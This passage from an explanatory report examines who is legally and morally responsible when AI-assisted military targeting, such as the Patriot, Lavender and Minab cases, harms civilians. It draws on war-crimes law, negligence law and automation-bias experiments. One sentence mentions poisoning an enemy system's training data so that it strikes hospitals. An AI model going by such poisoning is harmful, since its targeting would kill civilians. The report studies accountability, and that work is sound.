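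An even greater difficulty is that the subordinate must have committed a crime, and a machine cannot form the required intent. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the prohibited act should be enough. They compare machines to human subordinates who have an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. On one view of the law, the superiors of such people can still be liable for failing to prevent the act. Spadaro considers this a poor analogy because such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. Spadaro's argument seems the better reading of the present law. It also explains why the pilot's innocence can protect the commander, whose liability under this doctrine depends on someone else's crime.

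Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the doctrine of command responsibility by recognising AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to train these systems by testing and correcting them, and would be liable for violations they should have known about. Any discipline would fall on the people behind the system. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders if they had enough influence over the system.

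The proposal would encourage testing and cover people whom current doctrine usually misses. But Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks agency and intent, so judges would have to stop requiring that the subordinate commit a complete crime. Defence lawyers would cite Article 22 of the Rome Statute, which forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy. A procurement officer also has no power to order a pilot to hold fire. Legislators could create a new offence of failing to supervise a dangerous system, which would be more honest than treating a drone as if it had committed a crime.

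Command responsibility still applies between a commander and a human operator. Spadaro suggests that a commander's duty to prevent crimes includes training operators in how a system works and fails, limiting where and when they use it, and obtaining reports on its attacks. After one malfunction, both the operator and the commander are on notice. If the operator then attacks civilians with the required state of mind, a commander who did nothing may also be liable. To avoid liability, the commander may have to withdraw the system until engineers fix it.

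### Liability for the choice to deploy

A simpler answer is that commanders are directly responsible for their own decision to use the drones. This avoids the problem of the subordinate. Coco imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon in a city even though it has previously mistaken civilians for combatants. The weapon then destroys a school. Coco argues that, where recklessness is enough, the general could be guilty as a direct perpetrator of the crime of attacking civilians.

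The convoy case is harder, because sending drones to look for vehicles is not itself an attack. But if the commander ordered the pilot to strike, the commander could still be liable even though the pilot is innocent. The Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Coco doubts that this applies to an AI system, which is not a person, but the pilot is one. A commander who knew that the convoy was civilian and let the pilot rely on the drones' mistake would be using the pilot as an innocent instrument.

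Most commanders would know only an error rate. Suppose again that the drones misread one civilian convoy in fifty, that errors are independent, and that the drones examine 200 civilian convoys over a campaign. The chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. A prosecutor could call this virtual certainty, and Coco accepts that intent can be inferred when someone deploys a system knowing that it will inevitably cause unlawful consequences.

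But this argument may go too far. Human crews also make mistakes, so almost any long air campaign is virtually certain to include a mistaken strike. Courts do not infer from this that every air commander intends to attack civilians. The prosecutor would need to prove something more specific, such as a decision to skip an available check or to keep using the drones on a road where they had already failed.

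Scharf and Bazzy cite journalists' reports that the Israeli system Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as potential militants, with an error margin of up to ten per cent. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and describes its systems as tools for analysts. If the reports are right, officers who knew the error rate would struggle to claim that a mistake was unforeseeable, though they could still argue that they expected analysts to catch it.

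Direct liability works best against informed commanders and worst when a system fails for the first time. It also requires the person to have acted, and someone who watches the drones' video, sees luggage on the vehicles and says nothing has only failed to act. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability for committing a crime by omission seems to be limited to crimes of result. Such liability could cover the offence as defined in Additional Protocol I, which requires death or serious injury, but not as defined in the Rome Statute, which prohibits the act of directing the attack.

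Engineers are even harder to hold liable. Coco would hold a specialist directly liable for poisoning an enemy system's training data so that the system strikes hospitals, because the specialist intends that result. An engineer who tested the drones badly has no such intent. Spadaro adds that prosecutors would have to prove that the engineer's work caused the crime and connect that work to an armed conflict, which may be difficult if the engineer finished it years before the war.

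National military law can punish lesser faults. British and Australian service personnel commit an offence if they perform a duty negligently, and US personnel can be guilty of dereliction of duty through neglect. These offences could cover the pilot who did not look, the commander who ignored a test report, and the captain in the destroyer case, whose mistaken attack on an allied aircraft is not a war crime against civilians. But armed forces decide whether to charge anyone. The Pentagon punished nobody after a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021.

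### The state that sent them

Attributing the attack to a state is easier than convicting anyone. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The pilot's attack is therefore the state's act, regardless of whether the pilot or the drones contributed more.

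Attributing an attack to a state does not prove that the state broke the law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Spadaro notes that failing to take such precautions is not itself an international crime, but can make the state responsible. If the air force had time to check the target again and did not, the state may be in breach although the pilot is innocent.

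This duty has become more pressing as armed forces use AI to find targets faster. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) discusses it in connection with the US and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. US officials confirmed that AI had helped analysts identify potential targets for that attack. What counts as feasible should depend partly on choices made before an attack. A state that builds a system to produce targets faster than its officers can check them should not be excused by the resulting lack of time.

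A state can still avoid responsibility if its forces made a reasonable mistake after taking all feasible precautions. State responsibility therefore covers some cases that criminal law does not, but it does not guarantee compensation for every refugee killed. States must also prevent and suppress violations by their forces, an obligation that the debate on autonomous weapons neglects, according to a post published by the ICRC (2023).

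Victims have little power to enforce these rules. Their own state would have to bring a claim for them at the International Court of Justice, and could do so only if the attacking state had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Refugees are in an especially weak position because they may be fleeing the government that would have to bring their claim. If victims sue in another country's courts, the attacking state can usually plead immunity. The International Court of Justice upheld that immunity in *Germany v Italy* (2012), even for grave violations by German forces during the Second World War.

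A claim between states can still lead to compensation for victims' families. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes*, equipped with an advanced automated air defence system called Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims' families without admitting legal liability. No court ruled on who was at fault.

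### Negligence claims in Britain

A civil claim for negligence could avoid the problem of intent, because claimants would have to show only that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their loss. They could sue the defence ministry for its employees' carelessness and for its own planning failures. The pilot's honest belief would not by itself defeat the claim, because the court would ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have acted differently.

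Armed forces have a defence called combat immunity, under which courts will not judge whether people fighting an enemy took reasonable care. In *Mulcahy v Ministry of Defence* (1996), a British soldier claimed that his sergeant had negligently fired a howitzer during the 1991 Gulf War and damaged his hearing. The Court of Appeal held that soldiers do not owe each other a duty of care in battle. Such a rule would probably protect the convoy pilot.

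*Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) limited the immunity. Some of the claims arose in Iraq in 2003, when one British Challenger tank fired on another, killing two soldiers and seriously injuring two others. The claimants blamed the ministry rather than the crew that fired, arguing that it should have equipped the tanks with available technology for recognising friendly vehicles and trained soldiers better before deployment. Other claims concerned soldiers killed by roadside bombs while travelling in lightly armoured Land Rovers.

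The Supreme Court voted four to three to let the negligence claims go to trial, where the claimants would still have to prove them. The majority held that combat immunity should be interpreted narrowly and did not cover decisions about equipment and training made earlier and away from the battle. It also warned against imposing unrealistic duties on armed forces. The dissenting judges feared a great deal of litigation over military decisions.

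The reasoning in *Smith* suits human-machine teams well. A court could refuse to review the pilot's final decision but still examine why an officer chose a low threshold for reporting military vehicles, or why nobody tested the drones on civilian traffic. If the hacked robot in the platoon case had misled a British soldier into killing a comrade, the victim's family could argue that the ministry had failed to secure the software before deployment.

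The refugees' families would have a harder case than the soldiers in *Smith*, who were suing an employer that already owed them duties. The refugees are foreigners whom British forces attacked abroad. Under the Crown act of state doctrine, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Rahmatullah v Ministry of Defence* (2017), English courts will not allow some claims over acts the government authorised in military operations abroad. The Overseas Operations Act 2021 also sets an absolute limit of six years for most personal injury claims arising from such operations, although the period can start later if claimants did not know the relevant facts.

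German courts have been no more helpful to foreign civilians. Relatives of people killed in the Kunduz tanker strike sued Germany for compensation, but in 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that German law on the liability of public officials did not cover armed operations abroad. It also found that Klein had not breached his duties.

### A duty of care for Australian forces

Australian combat immunity comes from *Shaw Savill and Albion v Commonwealth* (1940), which concerned a wartime collision between a merchant ship and the warship HMAS *Adelaide*. The High Court accepted that forces owe no duty of care during actual operations against the enemy, but did not extend this immunity to everything the navy does in wartime.

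In *Do androids dream of a duty of care?*, Walker-Munro (2022) argues that Australian troops owe a duty of care, at home and overseas, whenever they are not engaged in actual attacks against the enemy. Walker-Munro also asks whether the Commonwealth of Australia should be vicariously liable for its forces' conduct overseas, meaning liable as their employer without being at fault itself.

The outcome of the convoy case could depend on whether the immunity covers whole operations or only attacks. Immunity for operations may protect everything from the drones' take-off to the strike. If it covers only attacks, a court could examine how the drones searched the road and how the crew handled early signs of error. Walker-Munro's narrower immunity suits these teams better because people and machines influence each other, and the decisive mistake may come long before anyone fires.

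But immunity could also produce arbitrary results. A pilot who repeatedly sends drones back for another look moves between searching and attacking within minutes, and it would be strange if the duty of care ended partway through the same exchange. Courts might do better to recognise a duty throughout and ask how much care was reasonable under fire, though that would give commanders less certainty than immunity does. Foreign victims would still have to show that the duty extended to them, and an Australian court might apply the law of the country where they died.

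### Immunities in the United States

The United States protects its armed forces and their suppliers more thoroughly. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the government for its employees' negligence, but excludes claims that arise from combatant activities in wartime, arise in a foreign country or concern decisions involving policy discretion. Either of the first two exclusions would probably defeat a claim by the refugees' families. US soldiers generally cannot sue the government either, because *Feres v United States* (1950) bars claims for injuries connected with military service. The family of a soldier killed because of a hacked robot would therefore have less chance against the US government than a British family has against the Ministry of Defence after *Smith*.

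Claimants may try the manufacturer instead. David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father blamed the escape hatch, which opened outwards and could not be pushed open against the water. A jury awarded $725,000. In *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

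1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that choosing a military design involves balancing safety against combat effectiveness, which is the government's job. If contractors had to pay for that choice, they would pass the cost on to the government.

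The defence is easier to apply to a hatch than to a learning system. An air force may specify that drones should identify 95 per cent of military vehicles without approving, or even being able to describe, how the software tells a truck from a bus. A claimant could argue that the government specified a level of performance and left the design to the company. Test records would also matter under the third condition, because a company that hid the fact that its drones misidentified civilian convoys would lose the defence. However, the condition covers only dangers the company knew about, so a company that tested too little to discover the problem might keep its protection.

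Plaintiffs who defeat the *Boyle* defence may still lose. After the *Vincennes* incident, families of the airliner's victims sued the US government and companies involved in making Aegis, which they alleged was defective. In *Koohi v United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It held that the exclusion for combatant activities protected the government, and that the same policy ruled out claims against the makers of weapons used in combat. The court did not decide whether Aegis had misled the crew. Other courts have since extended this protection to some contractors working alongside US forces, and in 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to consider its limits in *Hencely v Fluor*.

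The table sets out the gaps that remain in the convoy case.

| Possible defendant | When existing law can reach them | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | They knew the people were civilians, or in some courts took a known and unjustified risk; military discipline may cover carelessness | An honest belief produced by the drones defeats a war crimes charge |
| Commander | They intended the attack on civilians, in some courts recklessly accepted the risk, or failed to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates | A machine's error is not a subordinate's crime, and the first failure may be unforeseeable |
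| Engineer or tester | They deliberately made the system attack civilians | Careless testing is not a war crime, and the link to the attack may be hard to prove |
| Manufacturer | It sold a defective system and no military defence applies | In the United States, government approval of the design or use in combat may block the claim |
| Defence ministry | It prepared, equipped or trained its forces carelessly away from the fighting | Combat immunity and other barriers exclude many claims, especially by foreign civilians |
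| State | Its forces failed to take feasible precautions | A reasonable mistake may not be a breach, and victims usually cannot enforce the state's responsibility themselves |

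## How do people in these teams decide, and who is blamed when they fail?

Several legal tests that the convoy pilot might face depend on whether relying on the drones was reasonable. To judge that fairly, a court would need to know how careful people usually are when a machine advises them. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, at first mainly in aviation. More recent experiments measure how responsible people feel when they work with a machine, and whom outsiders blame when the work goes wrong.

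### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though better evidence against it is available. The convoy pilot made an error of commission if the luggage on the roofs was visible.

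In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with several gauges to watch. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right, and others had none. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were reliable.

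Professional experience does not remove the problem. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. This should worry anyone investigating an attack, because a pilot may sincerely testify to having checked a target when recordings show otherwise.

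Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their first answer after seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test any course.

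People are also easy to sway when deciding whether to kill. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed participants ambiguous images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially.

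These participants were not soldiers, and nobody's life was at stake. They were also not obviously careless, because they didn't know the advice was random, and an uncertain person may reasonably give weight to an adviser who seems competent. The students with reliable gauges had much less excuse, and a court should ask which group the convoy pilot resembled.

### Does accountability make people check?

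One argument for holding operators liable is that people who expect to answer for their mistakes will check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a version of this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a similar flying task. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards made fewer errors of omission and commission. Having to justify other parts of the task, such as how quickly they responded, did not have the same benefit.

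This is encouraging for regulators, but the effect depends heavily on what people must answer for. Crews may check more carefully if their air force asks them to justify wrong decisions. But much of that benefit may be lost if it also ranks them by how quickly they clear a list of targets.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. In the 1998 simulator study, researchers tried to make some airline pilots accountable, but this had no clear effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but perhaps conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. A remote threat of prosecution, mentioned once in training, may work more like the researchers' instruction than like a pilot's own sense of accountability.

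If officers expect punishment only for trusting a machine too much, some will start ignoring it when it is right, as the captain did in the destroyer case. Officers should have to justify how they weighed the available evidence, whether they followed the machine or overrode it. But holding them accountable can't help if they have no means of checking the machine.

### How responsible the operators feel

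In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével, Caspar and colleagues at the Royal Military Academy in Belgium asked future officers to play drone operators. The cadets decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without AI, one with an AI that favoured attacking, and one with an AI that favoured restraint.

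The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when either AI advised them than when they decided alone. If this happens in real operations, a machine could make an attack more likely and make the operator feel less responsible for it.

The researchers also used an indirect measure of the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of one's own actions. Oimann and Salatino (2025), also at the Belgian academy, explain that participants estimate the time between an action and an event that follows it. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they acted voluntarily than when somebody else moved their hand. On this measure, the cadets' sense of agency increased in the morally difficult trials. They apparently still felt that they were acting, even though they took less responsibility for what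 they did.

Hierarchy can have a similar effect without any machine. Oimann and Salatino review experiments by Caspar and colleagues in which one participant gave orders and another carried them out. Both had a reduced sense of agency, as if each had left the responsibility to the other. In another of these experiments, commanders rated themselves more responsible when giving orders to a robot than to a person.

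Oimann and Salatino ask whether such findings undermine the proposal to apply command responsibility to autonomous weapons. They conclude that the proposal is theoretically sound and should not be ruled out, but that it raises serious practical concerns that warrant caution. Society already holds commanders responsible for their troops' crimes, whether or not those commanders feel responsible.

This is right about blame after the event. A commander who didn't feel responsible may still have known the risks and had time to act. But feelings matter more before the event, because people who feel responsible have a stronger reason to ask questions. A law that makes a commander responsible may not produce the care it is supposed to encourage. The psychological findings also don't resolve Spadaro's legal objection to the proposal.

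### Whom outsiders blame

Outsiders may judge a team differently than its members do. In the four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, 1,801 English-speaking adults recruited online read about an employee who processed bank loans in a two-member team with either a colleague or an AI system. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but participants did not learn which member had caused it.

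Participants then used sliders to divide responsibility between the employee and the partner, from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the employee). Some participants imagined being the employee, and others judged a stranger. The table gives the average scores.

| The mistake | Whom participants judged | Number of participants | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | Effect size (*d*) |
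|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 302 | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Falsified financial information | A stranger | 602, shared with the next row | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | A stranger | See above | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Loans that clients could not repay | Themselves | 296 | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| Discriminatory lending | A stranger | 601, shared with the next row | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
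| Discriminatory lending | Themselves | See above | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the person with the AI partner would give the higher score about 57 per cent of the time with a *d* of 0.24, and about 69 per cent of the time with a *d* of 0.71. If the partner made no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent.

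The effect is therefore moderate, and people do not always blame the human most. In the smallest experiment on discriminatory lending, people who imagined working with an AI accepted more responsibility than people who imagined working with a colleague, but they still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the machine.

The researchers attribute the effect to *perceived autonomy*. People think an AI works within limits set by others, so they assume the human had more freedom to question or override it. In the experiment with 602 participants, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI partner raised the human's score. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgement they had already made. The researchers found no support for two other explanations, that AI threatens people's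 self-worth or that people think it lacks a mind.

In military teams, people often dispute whether the human was freer than the machine. A display that offers one option and ten seconds to decide may leave the convoy pilot with little more freedom than the software. An observer who assumes the pilot had much more freedom will tend to treat the pilot as what Elish called a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

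These results should not be applied directly to war, for several reasons. Participants were imagining scenarios about bank loans, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. More serious harm did not change the results, but the study compared falsified finances with misnumbered files, and neither is close to killing refugees. Participants could also use the sliders to assign responsibility to only two candidates, so they could not blame the manager who bought the system or the company that made it.

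The results also seem to conflict with those from the Belgian cadets, who felt less responsible when they worked with AI. But the cadet study compared having an AI adviser with deciding alone, while the bank study compared having an AI partner with having a human one. Any partner may make people feel less responsible, and a human partner may do so more than a machine.

Blame also changes when people know who did wrong. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, using cases in driving, medicine and military decision-making in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously and contributed to harm. In the first two studies, participants blamed an agent more if it had violated a norm, by about the same amount for humans and machines. In the third, the more blame one agent attracted, the less participants assigned to the other.

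The two sets of experiments are fairly consistent. Observers lean towards blaming the human when they don't know who made the mistake, but if they know which agent broke a rule, they base their blame on that. If this holds in military cases, a good record of what the drones displayed and what the pilot did would protect a careful pilot from being blamed by default. But Meier and colleagues studied agents who acted independently, and it is harder to say who broke a rule when each agent influenced the other.

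People tend to shift blame between agents, so public anger at the software may reduce the pressure to investigate those who approved it.

In experiments, too, people blame commanders. Oimann and Salatino describe a study by Kneer and Christen, who gave people in Japan, Germany and the United States Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. German and American participants held the commander more responsible for sending the weapon than for sending a human pilot who did the same thing, while Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible in both cases. Participants were also quite willing to hold the weapon itself responsible.

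Even so, they considered the commander who sent the machine less responsible than a human pilot who committed the crime. They thought that replacing the pilot with a machine did not transfer all of the pilot's responsibility to the commander. This resembles the gap that Matthias and Sparrow described, although a survey can show only that people perceive such a gap, not that nobody deserves the blame.

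### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Real inquiries have far more information than these participants had, and they sometimes reach surprisingly lenient conclusions about the people nearest the weapon. Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies objects by how they move. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of a US F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking the aircraft, injuring no one.

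The Tornado crew died because the Patriot system misclassified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed the missile was coming towards them. They queried it electronically but received no reply identifying it as friendly. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they thought was self-defence.

The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, traced the mistake to many earlier decisions. The classification criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a direct link to their battalion headquarters and had a poorer picture of the airspace. The Tornado's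 own identification equipment had probably failed.

The board also thought that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. Waiting was therefore possible in principle, but not very realistic for a crew who believed that a missile was about to hit them. An investigator who looked only at the final minute would have missed most of the causes.

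In 2005, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which a slow response could be fatal. In Iraq, however, there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so many flights, even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

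In both the Tornado and Hornet cases, the machine gave the crew a false classification, and people had created the conditions in which the crew was likely to accept it. No criminal prosecution over either shootdown is publicly known. It would have been unfair to punish the crew that shot down the Tornado for doing roughly what the Army had trained them to do. It is less clear why the people who set the criteria, designed the training and sent the battery out without its communications equipment should have faced no public sanction.

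### Lavender

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system concerns many more decisions. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli officers had relied on Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The Cove notes that his report drew on six unnamed intelligence officers, and that its figures for targets, errors and checking times are still disputed.

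According to Abraham's sources, officers often spent about twenty seconds on a recommendation before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources said the reported error rate of about ten per cent came from the army's manual check of several hundred results before it approved wider use. A junior officer who saw only a name on a screen may not have known the error rate.

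The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It called the published figures baseless. By its account, officers made their own assessments, and Lavender only gathered material for them. Whether this is true is crucial for assigning responsibility, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing records of what officers checked.

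By the reported figures, one officer spending twenty seconds on each of the 37,000 names could review them all in about 206 hours. Ten-minute checks would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly 39 eight-hour days for a team of 20. Even a large army would notice those extra hours, but it could staff them, so if the reports are right, the short checks were partly a decision about staffing.

The Cove also cites defence analyst Peter Layton, who argues that systems of this kind encourage automation bias and *action bias*, a preference for acting over waiting. Layton adds that these systems favour what they can count and targets that are easier to find.

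Israel has not published an inquiry into how officers used Lavender, and no one is publicly known to have been sanctioned for relying on it. The Cove concludes that an armed force using such systems on this scale needs a stated procedure, whichever version of events is true. Either officers had no adequate procedure and were left to decide for themselves how much checking was enough, or they had one and the military has not shown outsiders that they followed it.

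### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, while Türk (2026), the UN's human rights chief, spoke of a reported 168 victims. Iranian officials put the death toll above 175 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

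Early reports pointed to a US mistake but did not establish that AI was involved. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible for the attack. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, described a "targeting error". Stewart and Ali add that the officials who prepared the target information appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, so out-of-date intelligence alone could explain the attack.

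There was still good reason to ask about AI, because US forces used the Maven Smart System throughout the campaign. Maven is a decision-support system that combines intelligence and helps staff to plan attacks. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that Maven, which was built by Palantir and ran Anthropic's Claude model, helped to generate and prioritise targets. Stanley (2026), testifying for the Pentagon, told Congress that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Common Dreams reported in March that House Democrats had asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. None of this showed that Maven had played a part in this strike.

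The most direct evidence comes from a later Bloomberg investigation, which relied on people involved in the military's internal review and is summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included the site among those it recommended attacking on the first day of the war. According to Bloomberg's sources, some staff at US Central Command, which directed the campaign, trusted the system's recommendations too much.

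Maven had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions that changed their role. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

AI therefore probably played a part, by recommending a target based on an old record, but the sources are anonymous and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account. It is also unclear how much difference Maven made, because a human planner using the same record could have chosen the same building. Maven may have added most to the danger by making the recommendation look trustworthy and by leaving less time for anyone to notice a school.

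In October, retired General David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. Even if he is right, the person who decided may not have seen anything that contradicted the old label. Oliverio reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September had warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

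The official investigation has been slow. The Pentagon began an independent inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified in May that the case was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. In June, President Trump said he did not think the United States was responsible. In July, more than two dozen senators demanded that the Pentagon publish its findings. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November.

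By late October, the Pentagon had announced neither a release date nor any disciplinary action. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. To convict an individual, prosecutors would also have to answer the defence that the person honestly believed the old label.

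The military has changed its procedures without waiting for the findings to be published. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more publicly available information and must do more to review planned targets before an attack.

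These improvements could save lives, but they rely partly on Maven to check itself. Maven still cannot correct outdated information in the military's main databases, and an analyst who trusted its recommendations may trust its checks too. The changes do affect future responsibility, because after Minab no senior officer in Central Command could credibly claim not to know that an old record can pass through Maven and lead to an attack on a school.

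Minab also raises doubts about the claim that AI will make attacks more precise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars of early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia, found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This does not prove that the technology caused the increase, since the number and type of attacks may have changed too. But armed forces that justify faster targeting by its accuracy should be able to provide evidence of that accuracy.

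### Blame in experiments and sanctions in practice

The table compares the three cases.

| Case | The machine's part | What inquiries have established | Publicly known punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles | Broad criteria, poor preparation and excessive trust in automation contributed | No criminal prosecution |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Flagged suspected militants, according to disputed reports | No published inquiry into its use | None |
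| Minab, 2026 | Probably recommended the school as a target, using an old record | Initial inquiry found US forces likely responsible; full findings unpublished as of late October 2026 | None announced as of late October 2026 |

In the experiments, participants assigned a good deal of responsibility to the employee beside the machine and to the commander who sent it. In these three cases, however, armed forces have not publicly punished anyone in either role. Operators may have suffered in other ways, such as private reprimands, damaged careers or guilt, which public records would not show.

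Part of the explanation is that it is easy to assign responsibility on a slider, whereas a military prosecutor has to prove a specific offence. Armed forces also control most of the evidence, and a thorough investigation could embarrass senior officers or reveal how a system works. Light punishment may therefore reflect fair treatment of operators in one case and a lack of scrutiny in another.

Three cases cannot show that machines make punishment less likely, especially since armed forces often punish nobody for mistaken attacks that didn't involve AI. But they did punish people in two instructive cases. In the first, in April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt, a US F-16 pilot, bombed Canadian troops near Kandahar, Afghanistan, killing four. Schmidt thought they were firing at his flight, but a controller had told him to hold fire. The Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty in a disciplinary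 proceeding, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672.

In April 2024, Israeli drone strikes killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. The Israeli military concluded that the attack had seriously violated its orders and operating procedures, and within days it dismissed two officers and reprimanded others. This is close to what Meier and colleagues found in their experiments, where blame followed the violation of a norm.

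The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had largely followed their instructions, which were badly suited to the situation. People using newer systems may have no clear instructions to follow. The Cove notes that published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard a commander must meet when the recommendation to attack comes from AI. An officer who approves such a recommendation after twenty seconds may have behaved dangerously without breaking any rule. The same may be true of the people who set up the system, chose its data and decided how many officers would check it.

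## Could a chain of responsibility, borrowed from road freight law, work for military teams?

Road freight presents a similar problem. When an exhausted lorry driver causes a crash, police can easily find the driver, but a customer may have demanded an impossible delivery time and a scheduler may have left no time for sleep. Australian legislators responded by putting a safety duty on the people and companies who arrange the journey. Walker-Munro and Assaad want to adapt this "chain of responsibility" to military human-machine teams.

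### How the freight law works

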